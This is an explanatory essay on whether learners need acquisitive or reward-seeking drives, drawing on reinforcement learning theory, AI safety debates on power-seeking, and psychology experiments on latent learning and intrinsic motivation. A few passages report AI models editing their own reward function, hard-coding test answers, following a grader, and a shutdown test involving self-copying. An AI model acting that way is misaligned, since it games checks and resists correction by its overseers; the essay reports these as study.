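# Do learning agents need acquisitive drives? Evidence from intrinsic motivation research

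## What it means to say that a learner needs a drive to acquire

An acquisitive drive is a lasting tendency to gather reward, resources, options or control across many situations. Some researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence hold that a capable learner must have such a drive, or must at least want something, such as food, novelty or a higher score. Whether they are right matters for AI safety because engineers train many AI systems with rewards. If learning requires a drive to acquire, capable systems may tend to seek power, which means choosing actions that keep or widen their ability to reach many different goals.

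Saying that a learner needs a drive to acquire can mean any of three claims. The *signal claim* is that learning needs a learning signal, a quantity that a training process uses to change the learner, whether or not the learner represents or wants it. The *pursuit claim* is that the learner must be reward-seeking, meaning that it chooses actions because of its beliefs about what will bring reward. The *acquisition claim* is that the learner must gather resources, options or control.

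Suppose someone is learning to play darts in a pub. Each dart lands some distance from where she aimed, and her arm adjusts, mostly without her noticing. The miss is a learning signal, and she would not improve without it, but that doesn't mean she is pursuing the signal. She wants to hit the treble twenty, and if a friend offered to replace her score with a better one, she would refuse. Her opponent would accept, because he wants the number itself. He fits the pursuit claim, but he doesn't hoard darts or try to buy the pub, because he only wants a good score tonight. To expect him to hoard, we would have to assume something more, for instance that he wants the highest score of all time and that owning the pub would protect it.

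### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

Most of the dispute uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The program is the agent, and everything else is its environment. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, and receives a new state and a number, the reward. In a gridworld example from UT Austin lecture slides, each cell is a state and the agent can move in the four compass directions. Every step gives a reward of −1, so a six-step route to the goal totals −6 and a ten-step route totals −10.

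The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. Training looks for a policy with a high return, the total of the rewards still to come. Researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 now. A steady reward of 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. The discount factor matters for acquisition because an agent that gives future rewards little weight has little use for a stockpile.

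It also matters where the reward enters the learning. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, the update after an action is

θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the network, α for a small step size, and π(aₜ | sₜ) for the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The symbol ∇ gives the direction of change in θ that makes this action more likely. The return scales the change, so a high return moves θ a long way in that direction and a negative return moves it the opposite way. The rule does not require the network to receive the reward as an input, predict it, or represent it at all.

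Other methods add a value function, a learned estimate of the return from each state. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, explained the idea with chess in *Richard Sutton* (2025), a podcast interview with Patel. Taking a piece raises the player's estimate of winning, and that rise reinforces the move at once, long before the game ends. Such an agent does have a prediction of reward. How well a learner fits the pursuit claim may therefore depend on its algorithm.

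Another difficulty is that an agent learns only about what it tries. Someone who has found a decent café can go back every day (exploitation) or risk a worse lunch to find out about the others (exploration). Simple agents explore by occasionally acting at random. In a large world, an agent rarely finds anything this way, so some researchers add a curiosity bonus, a reward for novelty, prediction error or learning progress.

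### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

Reinforcement learning researchers often call the curiosity bonus an intrinsic reward, but psychologists use "intrinsic" differently. In psychology, intrinsic motivation means doing an activity for its own sake, as when a child does a jigsaw because she likes jigsaws. An extrinsic reward is one that somebody attaches from outside, such as pay or a prize. In reinforcement learning, an intrinsic reward is one that the program computes from the agent's own experience rather than from the task. The program adds this reward to the return just as it would add a game score. If an agent explored because it got one point for every new room, a psychologist might well call those points an extrinsic reward.

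The two fields also draw the line between inside and outside in different places. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) count only the decision-making part as the agent, and treat its body and the source of its reward as part of the environment. On that definition, a squirrel's hunger comes from outside the agent, although we would ordinarily call it internal to the squirrel.

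An intrinsic reward does not have to be an end in itself. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes a system that builds an intrinsic reward function and optimises it as a means of satisfying its user. Writers on AI safety use "intrinsic" in a sense closer to the psychologists' sense. They call power-seeking intrinsic when an agent seeks power for its own sake, and instrumental when it seeks power as a means to some other goal. An agent can learn entirely from a curiosity bonus and have no intrinsic power-seeking.

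### The case that reward is enough

The best-known argument for the importance of reward comes from David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, all then at DeepMind. They hypothesise that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Their main illustration is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To do well, it must recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to cache them, remember the caches and bluff its rivals about where they are. Perception, memory and social cunning then need no separate goals, because pursuing one goal in a complicated world requires all of them. Part of their evidence is the program AlphaZero, whose reward in Go was zero until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that reward, it worked out new openings and learned to balance influence against territory.

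"Reward is enough" also argues that the choice of reward hardly matters. Its example is a signal that gives +1 for each round pebble collected. To maximise it, an agent might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles, invent machinery or build a pebble-collecting corporation. The paper presents these as abilities, but they also describe an acquisitive agent, and the example is the closest the paper comes to claiming that a learner needs a drive to acquire. However, the signal itself builds in acquisition, because it rewards collecting and never runs out. AlphaZero, by contrast, received one reward per game, in a world that contained only a board.

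Silver and colleagues consider alternatives to reward and find each one too weak. Prediction helps an agent understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing actions. Imitation limits it to what people already do, and a large record of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how fast reward-driven agents would learn, and they call the route from reward to general intelligence a conjecture.

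Silver and Sutton later developed the conjecture into a research programme. They argue that systems that learn from human ratings are limited because they cannot discover strategies that the raters undervalue. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of actions, such as exam results for a language tutor or heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. Their list of possible signals includes profit, sales, income and stocks, and an agent trained on one of those would be gathering resources by design. But they propose using a neural network to select and combine signals to suit each user's goal, and correcting it with the user's feedback. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the same idea. Fortune (2026) reported in September that it aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning.

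Sutton's view is partly a matter of definition. He told Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and that a system without one merely behaves. In his view, predicting the next word is not a goal because it doesn't change the world. In 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he repeated that a goal is central to intelligence and estimated that fluent language use makes up about a quarter of intelligence. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, no experiment could find an intelligent system without them. The definition doesn't specify which goals, and Sutton calls the reward function arbitrary. It might reward winning at chess, finding nuts, or avoiding pain. He would add a component for growing understanding of one's environment, but he does not mention control.

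He also makes clear that much learning does not come from reward. An agent learns what its actions will lead to by acting and watching the result, which is a learning signal but not a reward. *Reward is enough* is explicitly neutral about what goes on inside an agent. It asks what behaviour would score well, and a squirrel could behave that way without ever thinking about satiation. The paper therefore supports a strong form of the signal claim and leaves the pursuit claim open.

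Several replies disputed the word "enough". Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that intelligence involves balancing conflicting objectives, which one number may not capture. They added that even if one number did suffice, maximising it would make harmful outcomes much more likely. Silver and colleagues had already given a partial answer by arguing that one number can represent a weighted mix of objectives, different trade-offs over time, or an aversion to risk. The dispute is unresolved. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) agrees with Vamplew about human motivation but concedes that rewards made of several numbers bring problems of their own. *Reward is not enough* (2022) is harsher, arguing that reward maximisation neither explains the observations nor helps as a framework for thought.

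*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines Sutton's older idea that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single received number. It specifies the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold, rather than simply accepting or rejecting the idea. Sutton's idea is about what rewards can express and *Reward is enough* is about the abilities an agent would develop by pursuing a reward, but neither thesis describes what a trained system wants.

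### The case against reward as the learner's aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, addresses the pursuit claim directly. His argument starts from how reward changes a learner. When a man eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in his brain, which then strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as that the shop is nearby, that these friends are fun, and that he should lift the slice. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if he was having any. Similarly, when a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the presses build up the robot's tendencies to spot and grab rubbish. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, nothing in its history has made it want button presses. If it pressed the button, it would become a machine that no longer clears rubbish, which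 is a loss by its current values.

Training keeps the policies that score well, but Turner argues that this doesn't particularly favour policies that aim at the score, because training selects just as hard for whatever goes along with it. If the goal is the only red object in the room, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness but did not produce creatures that aim at it. The theorems that guarantee convergence to a reward-maximising policy assume that the agent tries everything, including things a sensible learner would avoid, such as hard drugs.

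This seems right in that the pursuit claim does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but how widely the argument applies is less clear. Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods of the kind described above. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. Turner suspects that the key factor is how much of the agent's computation consists of searching ahead when it makes a choice. His test for a "reward optimizer" is also demanding, since the agent must reliably prefer reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. A learner could therefore do a fair amount of reward-seeking and still not qualify. He also admits in a footnote that most people, offered either pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without pizza, would probably take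 the pleasure.

TurnTrout has since withdrawn one argument from his 2022 essay, which assumed that a system early in its training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Language models have already read about reward before their reinforcement learning starts. In a follow-up essay, he rates reward-seeking as a primary aim more likely than he did before, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it unprompted. He points to an Anthropic experiment that nudged the model Claude towards editing its own reward function, which it did in 8 of 33,000 trials. Models often cheat on tasks, for example by hard-coding the answers to a test, but he counts this as finding an unintended solution, which does not by itself show that the model wants the reward. Later measurements on an OpenAI model that came to follow its grader, the process that scores its outputs, bear more directly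 on his prediction.

Even if Turner is right about reward, a learner could still be acquisitive, seeking power without seeking reward. In one of his notes, he relays Quintin Pope's remark that the robot might still seek control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values.

### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun reject the acquisition claim. Pinker's *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and treats the goal itself as separate: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that despots exist because natural selection shaped certain circuits in one species of primate. *We're told to fear robots*, an excerpt in Popular Science from a later book of his, traces the fear of AI to a picture of intelligence that owes more to Nietzsche's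 will to power than to science.

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave the biological version in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that intelligence doesn't produce a drive for domination, any more than horns do. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI never went through natural selection and can serve whatever goals people set. Female Asian elephants, which are among the most intelligent animals, live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. This comparison is evidence against a link between intelligence and social rank. It is less relevant to resources, because animals can acquire those without dominating others, as squirrels do when they hoard nuts.

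LeCun's technical work suggests how learning might be separate from wanting in a machine. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Dædalus*, discusses systems that learn by prediction, such as a network trained on video to predict what comes next in an abstract summary of the scene. This training uses prediction error as the learning signal and produces a world model. The goal is introduced only at the planning stage, when someone specifies a target state and an optimisation procedure works out the actions that lead to it.

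The standard answer is that a planner with almost any goal will find survival and resources useful. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave this answer in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) when asked whether Claude has a survival instinct. He replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. The article is sceptical of the test behind his remarks, in which researchers told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs, then gave it an email that announced its shutdown and explained how it could copy itself.

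Hinton's point is compatible with Pinker's. Pinker and LeCun deny that intelligence brings intrinsic power-seeking, while Hinton asserts that goals bring instrumental power-seeking. Pinker does touch on the instrumental worry, with the case of an AI that commandeers energy at the expense of human safety, but he answers that AI progress is so slow that engineers will have plenty of time to add safeguards. That answer is much weaker now because progress since 2015 has not been slow, though his distinction between being smart and wanting something still holds. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that nearly all takeover stories assume an autonomous agent with a single unified goal, and that language models may not be such agents. The question of how many goals favour keeping one's options open is partly mathematical, and researchers have studied it in small decision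 problems.

### Three questions to ask of any learner

The training set-up usually shows which quantity changed the learner, and so what drove the learning. An experimenter can also withhold the reward and see whether learning stops, as researchers did when they let rats explore a maze before putting food in it.

Good performance alone doesn't show what the learner came to pursue, because the same performance fits many different aims. To find out, one needs a situation in which pursuing the reward and doing the task require different actions, such as the offer of the chalk in the pub.

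An observer can try to measure how much a learner has accumulated in resources, options or control. The amount alone is weak evidence of an acquisitive drive, because an agent rewarded for each pebble it collects will accumulate pebbles. Better evidence would be an agent that keeps gathering across different situations when nothing in its task rewards it for doing so.

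## Rats that learned a maze before there was food in it

Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, based one of the leading learning theories of the 1930s and 1940s on the relief of needs. He held that a drive, such as hunger, is a state of the nervous system caused by some lack or imbalance. Croake (1963) explains in *The Effect of Unrewarded Exploration Upon Maze Learning in Rats* that Hull thought an animal learned a response only if it occurred together with an event that reduced a drive. Suppose a hungry rat turns left at a junction and finds food. Eating relieves the hunger, and the relief strengthens the connection between the sight of that junction and turning left. Under this theory, a rat should not learn a maze if none of its turns leads to such relief.

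This is much more specific than the signal claim, because Hull said the learning signal had to be the relief of a need.

Edward Tolman, who ran a rat laboratory at Berkeley, found this hard to believe. *Edward Chace Tolman* (Ritchie, 1964) reprints a memoir in which he explains why. He accepted that motivation matters to learning, but he couldn't see how a relief that was already over could strengthen certain nerve connections merely because they had been the last to fire. He complained that in an older version of the theory, pleasantness was shot at the animal as if from a squirt gun. He thought a rat running a maze was learning the layout.

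### Ten days with an empty goal box

Tolman's student Hugh Blodgett ran the first important test in 1929, and Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated it in 1930 with a longer maze and more rats. Their maze was a chain of fourteen T-shaped junctions, each with one arm that led onwards and one that was a dead end. Entering a dead end counted as an error. All the rats were hungry, and each ran the maze once a day. One group always found food in the goal box at the end, and another never did. A third group found the box empty for the first ten days, then found food in it on day 11.

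The rats that were always fed made fewer errors each day. The other two groups kept entering dead ends, although Ormrod (2008) notes that they improved somewhat. The food could not affect the third group's run on day 11, because the rats found it only at the end. On day 12 their errors fell sharply, and according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary, they now did as well as the rats that had been fed in the maze every day. Ormrod adds that they went on to do better.

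If each meal strengthened the correct turns a little, one meal should have produced about one day's worth of improvement. The third group improved much faster than that, reaching a level that had taken the always-fed rats many days. It must have learned most of the layout earlier, without a reward. An agent trained with the simplest policy-gradient rule, by contrast, would be unchanged after ten runs with a return of zero.

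Tolman called this latent learning. The idea depends on a distinction between learning, which is a change in what an animal knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does on a given day. A commuter who has walked past a pharmacy for a year may know where it is, but nobody can tell from her route until she needs aspirin.

### Was the maze really without reward?

Drive theorists replied that unfed rats may have been rewarded in other ways. The experimenter lifted each rat out of the goal box at the end of its run, which may have been a relief if the rat disliked the maze. Dead ends may also be unpleasant in themselves. Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl let hungry rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze with no food or water in it, and the rats came to avoid the dead ends. According to Croake's (1973) literature review, *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*, they attributed this to the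 reward of escaping from a blind alley. That would account for the modest improvement in Tolman's unfed rats. Exploring might be rewarding too, in which case the maze was never free of reward.

Hull also changed his theory. In his later work the tendency to perform a response was a product of several terms, and leaving out the minor ones it comes to

E = H × D × K

where H is the strength of the habit, D is drive and K is incentive, which depends on the size of the reward. Take a rat with a habit of 0.6 and a drive of 0.8. If finding food raises K from 0.1 to 0.9, E goes from 0.048 to 0.432. Performance rises ninefold overnight while the habit stays the same. So the new theory could accommodate a sudden drop in errors, but only by separating learning from performance, which had been Tolman's point. It still required some reward during the first ten days to build up H. Hull's ally Kenneth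 Spence eventually gave up even that, and let habits of this kind grow with practice alone.

Other experimenters tried to remove the hidden rewards. Claude Buxton let rats spend three nights in a twelve-junction maze, varying where he put them in and took them out so that they wouldn't associate any one spot with leaving the maze. He then gave each hungry rat a few bites of food in the goal box and put it down at the entrance. Rats that had explored the maze found their way back to the goal box better than rats that had not. John Seward let rats explore a simple T-shaped maze whose two end boxes looked different. Later he carried each rat to one of the boxes, fed it there, and returned it to the start. Almost all of them went to the side where they had been fed, even though they had not been rewarded for making that turn, while rats that had never explored the maze did no better than chance.

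Tolman and Henry Gleitman used a similar method to turn rats away from a place. They fed rats equally often in both end boxes, then took the boxes to another room and gave each rat food in one and an electric shock in the other. When they put the boxes back two hours later, 22 of 25 rats avoided the side with the shock box. Food had been present throughout training, so the rats had not learned without reward. But their avoidance is hard to explain as a stamped-in habit, because both turns had led to food equally often and neither had led straight to a shock.

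The full record is more mixed than these examples suggest. Croake groups the studies by what the rats experienced before the test, and the totals from his lists are as follows.

| Before the test | Found latent learning | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to an empty or barely rewarded goal box | 6 | 2 |
| Usually free exploration of an empty maze | 9 | 2 |
| Runs past food or water when the rats wanted neither | 6 | 2 |
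| Runs when hungry or thirsty, past a reward for some other need | 6 | 11 |

The two failures in the top row were direct repetitions of Blodgett's experiment. Croake suggests that they failed because the experimenters used dry pellets where Blodgett had used wet mash, and in one case because the rats had run mazes before. The results in the bottom row count most against Tolman. A thirsty rat that passes food on its way to water often cannot find the food later, when it is hungry. Croake thinks a strong drive distracts the rat from everything else, which would mean that wanting something badly can interfere with learning.

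Croake concludes that well-controlled experiments do show latent learning. That seems a fair reading, though he looks much harder for faults in the studies that didn't find it than in those that did. He counts one study as positive even though, by his own account, its results were not statistically significant. One of the two experiments that he says removed every possibility of reward is his own.

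Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and objected to two claims: the common one that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement, and the claim that behavioural theories could not explain the results. The evidence is weaker still for a separate experiment of Tolman's, in which rats seemed to take a shortcut they had never used. Kim, in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, notes that several later studies failed to reproduce it. The idea that rats form something like a mental map depends partly on the shortcut result, but latent learning does not.

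Neuroscientists can now look for learning in the brain before it shows in behaviour. In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (2025), Lin Zhong, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues recorded up to 90,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice running through virtual corridors. Some mice got rewards for telling the corridors apart, and others ran through them without rewards. Most of the changes in the cortex appeared in both groups, and in another experiment, mice with earlier unrewarded exposure learned a rewarded task faster. A signal that rose as a reward approached appeared only in the mice trained on the task. Its absence in the other mice makes it less plausible that a hidden reward caused the shared changes, although recordings from visual cortex can't rule out a reward signal elsewhere in the brain.

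Learning can therefore happen before an experimenter provides any reward, while performance depends heavily on whether there is something to gain. Language models similarly learn to predict text before anyone rewards an answer. The claim that learning needs a signal still holds, because something must have changed the rats, perhaps the difference between what they expected around a corner and what they saw there. Whether learning needs any wanting is still an open question, because the rats had to walk around the maze to learn it and nobody made them walk.

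### Monkeys that opened puzzles for nothing

Drive theory also had trouble explaining why the rats walked around the maze at all. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) notes that the theory could not account for play and exploration, which seemed to happen spontaneously and without outside reinforcement.

The best-known example is a 1950 study from Harry Harlow's primate laboratory at the University of Wisconsin, in which Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer gave eight rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle. To open it, a monkey had to pull out a pin, undo a hook and lift a hinged cover, and there was nothing underneath. Four of the monkeys had the assembled puzzle in their cages for twelve days, while the other four had the same puzzle with its parts already undone. When the experimenters then tested all eight, the monkeys that had lived with the assembled puzzle usually opened it within a minute.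 They had learned the sequence of movements even though it brought them no food.

Then the experimenters put a raisin inside. On Hull's theory this should have helped, but the practised monkeys made more mistakes and solved the puzzle less often. This may be an early sign that rewards can spoil an interest, a possibility that psychologists later tested on people. But a monkey in a hurry for the raisin, tugging at the cover before dealing with the pin, would also make more mistakes. Four practised monkeys are too few to tell which explanation is right.

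Harlow's colleague Robert Butler found that monkeys would also work to see out of a closed box. The box had two small doors marked in different colours, and the monkeys learned which colour to push when the only reward was half a minute of looking out at the laboratory. The Scientific American introduction to Butler's *Curiosity in Monkeys* (1954) suggests that curiosity may be a more fundamental part of a primate's make-up than people had thought.

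### A drive for every activity

Harlow's team explained their result by proposing that monkeys have a manipulation drive, which might be as basic as hunger. In 1950 the British psychologist Daniel Berlyne described a curiosity drive that fit Hull's theory. Something novel arouses the drive, the animal inspects the novel thing, and the drive fades as the thing becomes familiar. Learning would still come from reducing a drive, but there would be more drives than before.

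Robert White, a Harvard psychologist, raised a problem with this in his 1959 article *Motivation Reconsidered*. Rats will learn to take a path that leads to new territory. But arriving somewhere new ought to raise the curiosity drive, and an animal that learns only when its drives are reduced should prefer a place it already knows. Berlyne later answered that monotony is also a disturbed state, which novelty relieves. That answer saves the theory, but if both novelty and the lack of it can create the drive, it is hard to think of any exploratory behavior that would count against the theory.

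White proposed a motive for competence. He noticed that babies grasp, crawl, bang things and drop them when they are fed, rested and comfortable. He argued that having an effect on something holds their attention, and he called this effectance motivation. It corrects no bodily deficit and, unlike a meal, has no natural end. In 1918, Robert Woodworth had already stressed what Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) quote as the "pleasure of being a cause". Woodworth thought hunger and thirst often interrupt this sort of activity rather than motivate it.

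If the only evidence for a manipulation drive is that monkeys manipulate things, the drive names the behavior without explaining it. Psychologists were complaining about this before Harlow's monkey experiments. *Toward a scientific analysis of motivation*, which surveyed the literature of 1928 to 1938, called the psychology of motivation "deplorable", partly because writers used motivation to explain almost everything, including learning and choosing.

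A drive can still help explain behaviour if it predicts something other than the behaviour that suggested it. Hunger does this because it grows with hours since the last meal, falls with eating, and affects what an animal does in mazes, cages and fields. Carl Warden tried to measure drives by counting how often a rat would cross an electrified grille to reach food, a mate, its young or a place to explore. A curiosity drive that passes such tests is a real hypothesis, though a vaguer one than hunger. Programmers who give a game-playing agent a curiosity bonus avoid circular explanations because they have to specify how to calculate the bonus before the agent acts.

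White's proposal comes closest of these to the acquisition claim, since we might expect a creature that enjoys having effects to want more and more control. But his evidence doesn't go that far. A baby who drops a spoon from a high chair nine times wants to see it fall again, and shows no interest in collecting spoons. She becomes more capable, which White thought was the motive's biological function, but she can gain a great deal of ability without aiming at it. Similarly, the rats in the empty maze learned where the dead ends were without showing any sign of wanting to possess the maze.

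## People paid for tasks they already enjoyed

Harlow's monkeys got worse at their puzzle once it had a raisin inside, and psychologists wondered whether payment might affect people similarly. In *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), Edward Deci asked what would happen to a boy who enjoys mowing lawns if someone started paying him for it.

According to *Beyond Reinforcement*, behaviourists of the time predicted that the boy would mow more while he was paid and drift back to his old habits when the money stopped. Deci suspected that he would end up mowing less than he had before anyone paid him. That would be crowding out, a fall in intrinsic motivation caused by an extrinsic reward. Crowding out matters to the pursuit claim because, if it happens, a reward can change what a learner pursues as well as how hard the learner works.

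### A dollar a puzzle

Deci's first experiment used Soma, a puzzle in which people fit solid shapes together to match a drawing. Twenty-four college students came for three sessions on different days. In the middle of each session, the experimenter made an excuse, told the student to do whatever he or she liked, and left the room for eight minutes. The room had magazines and more puzzles. Deci watched through a one-way mirror and timed how long each student kept working on the puzzles. He used this time to measure intrinsic motivation, because the students thought nobody was watching and had nothing to gain by continuing.

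In the second session, Deci offered twelve of the students a dollar for every puzzle they solved. In the third, he told them that the money had run out. The other twelve never heard about any money. His test statistic was

(E₃ − E₁) − (C₃ − C₁)

where E is the average number of seconds that the paid group spent puzzling during the break, C is the same for the unpaid group, and the small numbers give the session. Subtracting the unpaid group's change removes anything that would have happened anyway, such as students getting tired of Soma. Lavorata (2013), in *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, gives the result as a relative loss of 77.6 seconds for the paid group, about a sixth of the break.

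Lavorata calls this drop significant. In *Beyond Reinforcement*, Richard Ryan, who has worked with Deci for decades, and his two co-authors call it marginally significant and say that a journal would probably reject Deci's paper today. They think the paper mattered because of its method, the free-choice period, which most later experiments copied.

Deci also studied two teams of four people who wrote headlines for a college newspaper. He paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks and then stopped. The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team showed little further improvement. Deci treated speed as a sign of interest, which is debatable, since someone who has lost interest may also write quickly. In a third experiment, he used Soma puzzles again but offered praise instead of money, such as telling students they had done very well on a puzzle many others had failed to complete.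 The students he praised kept working on the puzzles voluntarily, while the others did so less as the sessions went on.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published a similar experiment in 1973, with children aged three to five at a nursery school on the Stanford campus. They promised some children a "good player" certificate for drawing, surprised others with the same certificate afterwards, and gave a third group no certificate for drawing. Days later, the researchers put out the drawing materials during free play and watched from behind a one-way mirror. The children who had been promised a certificate spent 8.59 per cent of the time drawing, compared with 16.73 per cent for those who had received nothing. (Lavorata reports these figures as percentages of children, but the researchers measured time.) The surprise certificate did not reduce the time children spent drawing.

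This is better evidence than the Soma study. The gap is large, and the children were at their own nursery. The surprised children received the same certificate, so the difference came from promising it in advance.

### Why a reward might spoil an interest

Deci and Ryan's explanation, cognitive evaluation theory, assumes that people need to feel competent and autonomous, which means feeling that their actions come from themselves. A reward can make people feel that they are doing an activity because of somebody else, but it can also be a sign that they are good at it. The theory predicts that interest falls when the feeling of being controlled is stronger and rises when the sign of competence is stronger.

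Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, apply this theory to different kinds of payment. If a student gets five dollars for coming to the laboratory, whether or not she touches the puzzles, the money doesn't control what she does there and she learns nothing about her skill from it, so her interest should stay the same. If she is paid for working on the puzzles, she may feel controlled and still learns nothing about her skill, so her interest should fall. If she has to finish them to be paid, the control is tighter, but she also learns from the payment that she succeeded. If she has to beat 80 per cent of the other students, the control is tighter still, but winning is very good news about her ability. The theory doesn't specify exactly how the opposing effects will balance in the last two cases, which makes it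 harder to refute.

The theory does better at explaining the effects of praise. It predicts that praise will help less if it puts pressure on the person, and two experiments tested this. In one, the experimenter told some people, "Excellent, you should keep up the good work," and told others only their scores and that these were well above average. The people who heard the word "should" showed less interest afterwards. An explanation based only on whether the feedback was pleasant would not predict this.

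Lepper and his colleagues preferred an explanation based on self-perception. On this view, people often don't know directly why they do things, so they infer the reason from the circumstances, as an onlooker would. A girl notices that she is drawing and that someone has promised her a certificate for it. Because the certificate is reason enough to draw, she gives less weight to the possibility that she likes drawing. By the next free play, she thinks of drawing as something one does for certificates, and there is no certificate on offer. The surprised children drew without expecting a certificate, so they couldn't explain their drawing that way.

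Cognitive evaluation theory also predicts that surprise rewards are harmless, since people can't feel controlled by a reward they don't know about. The nursery result therefore fits both theories. A later study with toddlers may count slightly against self-perception. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that when an adult dropped something, children of about 20 months helped nearly 90 per cent of the time. The adult thanked some of the children, gave others a cube that worked a musical toy, and did not respond to the rest. When the children later had another chance to help, those who had earned cubes helped less than the others. A toddler seems unlikely to review the evidence about her own motives, although she might learn, without putting it into words, that helping is the kind of thing that earns cubes.

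Economists usually look for what an offer tells the person who receives it. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, consider a manager, teacher or parent who knows something that the worker or child does not, such as how unpleasant a task is. Imagine that half of the jobs a manager hands out are dull, and that she offers a bonus for 80 per cent of the dull ones and 20 per cent of the pleasant ones. A new employee who knows this and hears about a bonus should raise his estimate that the job is dull from 50 per cent to

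(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80 per cent.

While the bonus lasts, the money may outweigh his belief that the job is dull. When it ends, he still holds that belief, and he is less willing to do the job than if she had never offered the bonus. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that such incentives motivate people weakly in the short run and reduce their motivation in the long run. The same reasoning applies to ability. A father who promises his son fifty pounds for passing maths may let slip that he expects the boy to fail.

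The signalling account makes a lot of sense for new employees but much less for Deci's students, who had already spent a whole session on the Soma puzzles before he mentioned money and so knew whether they were fun. Goswami (2016) points out in *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Post-Reward Task Engagement* that such first-hand experience should weaken any signal.

All three explanations require the learner to notice the reward and interpret it. The policy-gradient rule described earlier has no such step. An agent trained that way might still lose interest in a task when a bonus ends, but for a different reason. Later work on game-playing agents lets us check whether this happens. The result with surprise certificates also fits Turner's point that reward strengthens thoughts about reward only in a learner who is having them. The children who drew with a certificate in mind came to treat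 drawing as a way to get one, while the surprised children did not. This is only a parallel, because the psychologists attribute the result to how the children interpreted the reward, while Turner attributes his cases to reinforcement.

### The dispute over size

By the 1990s, psychologists had run over a hundred experiments and could not agree on how to interpret them. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled the results in 1994 and concluded that, on the whole, rewards do not reduce intrinsic motivation. They told teachers there was no reason to avoid incentive schemes and recommended abandoning cognitive evaluation theory. Two years later, Cameron and Robert Eisenberger wrote that the supposed harm was largely a myth.

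Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan answered in 1999 with their own analysis of 128 experiments. They expressed each result as Cohen's d, the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If the standard deviation of time spent on puzzles during a break is 150 seconds, a d of −0.40 means that the rewarded group spends an average of one minute less on them than the unrewarded group.

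| What the person received | Effect on free-choice behaviour (d) | Effect on reported interest (d) |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| A reward for finishing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| A reward for doing it well | −0.28 | not significant |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.31 |

These are moderate effects. If scores are normally distributed, a d of −0.40 means that about a third of the unrewarded people would still show less interest than the average rewarded person. Prizes and money tended to reduce interest more in children than in college students, and praise tended to increase it less. The order of the first three rows is roughly what cognitive evaluation theory predicts, since people also learn from a reward for doing well that they are competent. But those rows differ much less from one another than from praise.

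Two teams reached very different conclusions from the same literature. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, attribute the difference to several decisions by Cameron and Pierce, who combined boring tasks with interesting ones, counted some measurements taken while the reward was still on offer, and sometimes chose unsuitable control groups. Cameron and Pierce also discarded about 20 per cent of the results as outliers, compared with 4 per cent in the new analysis.

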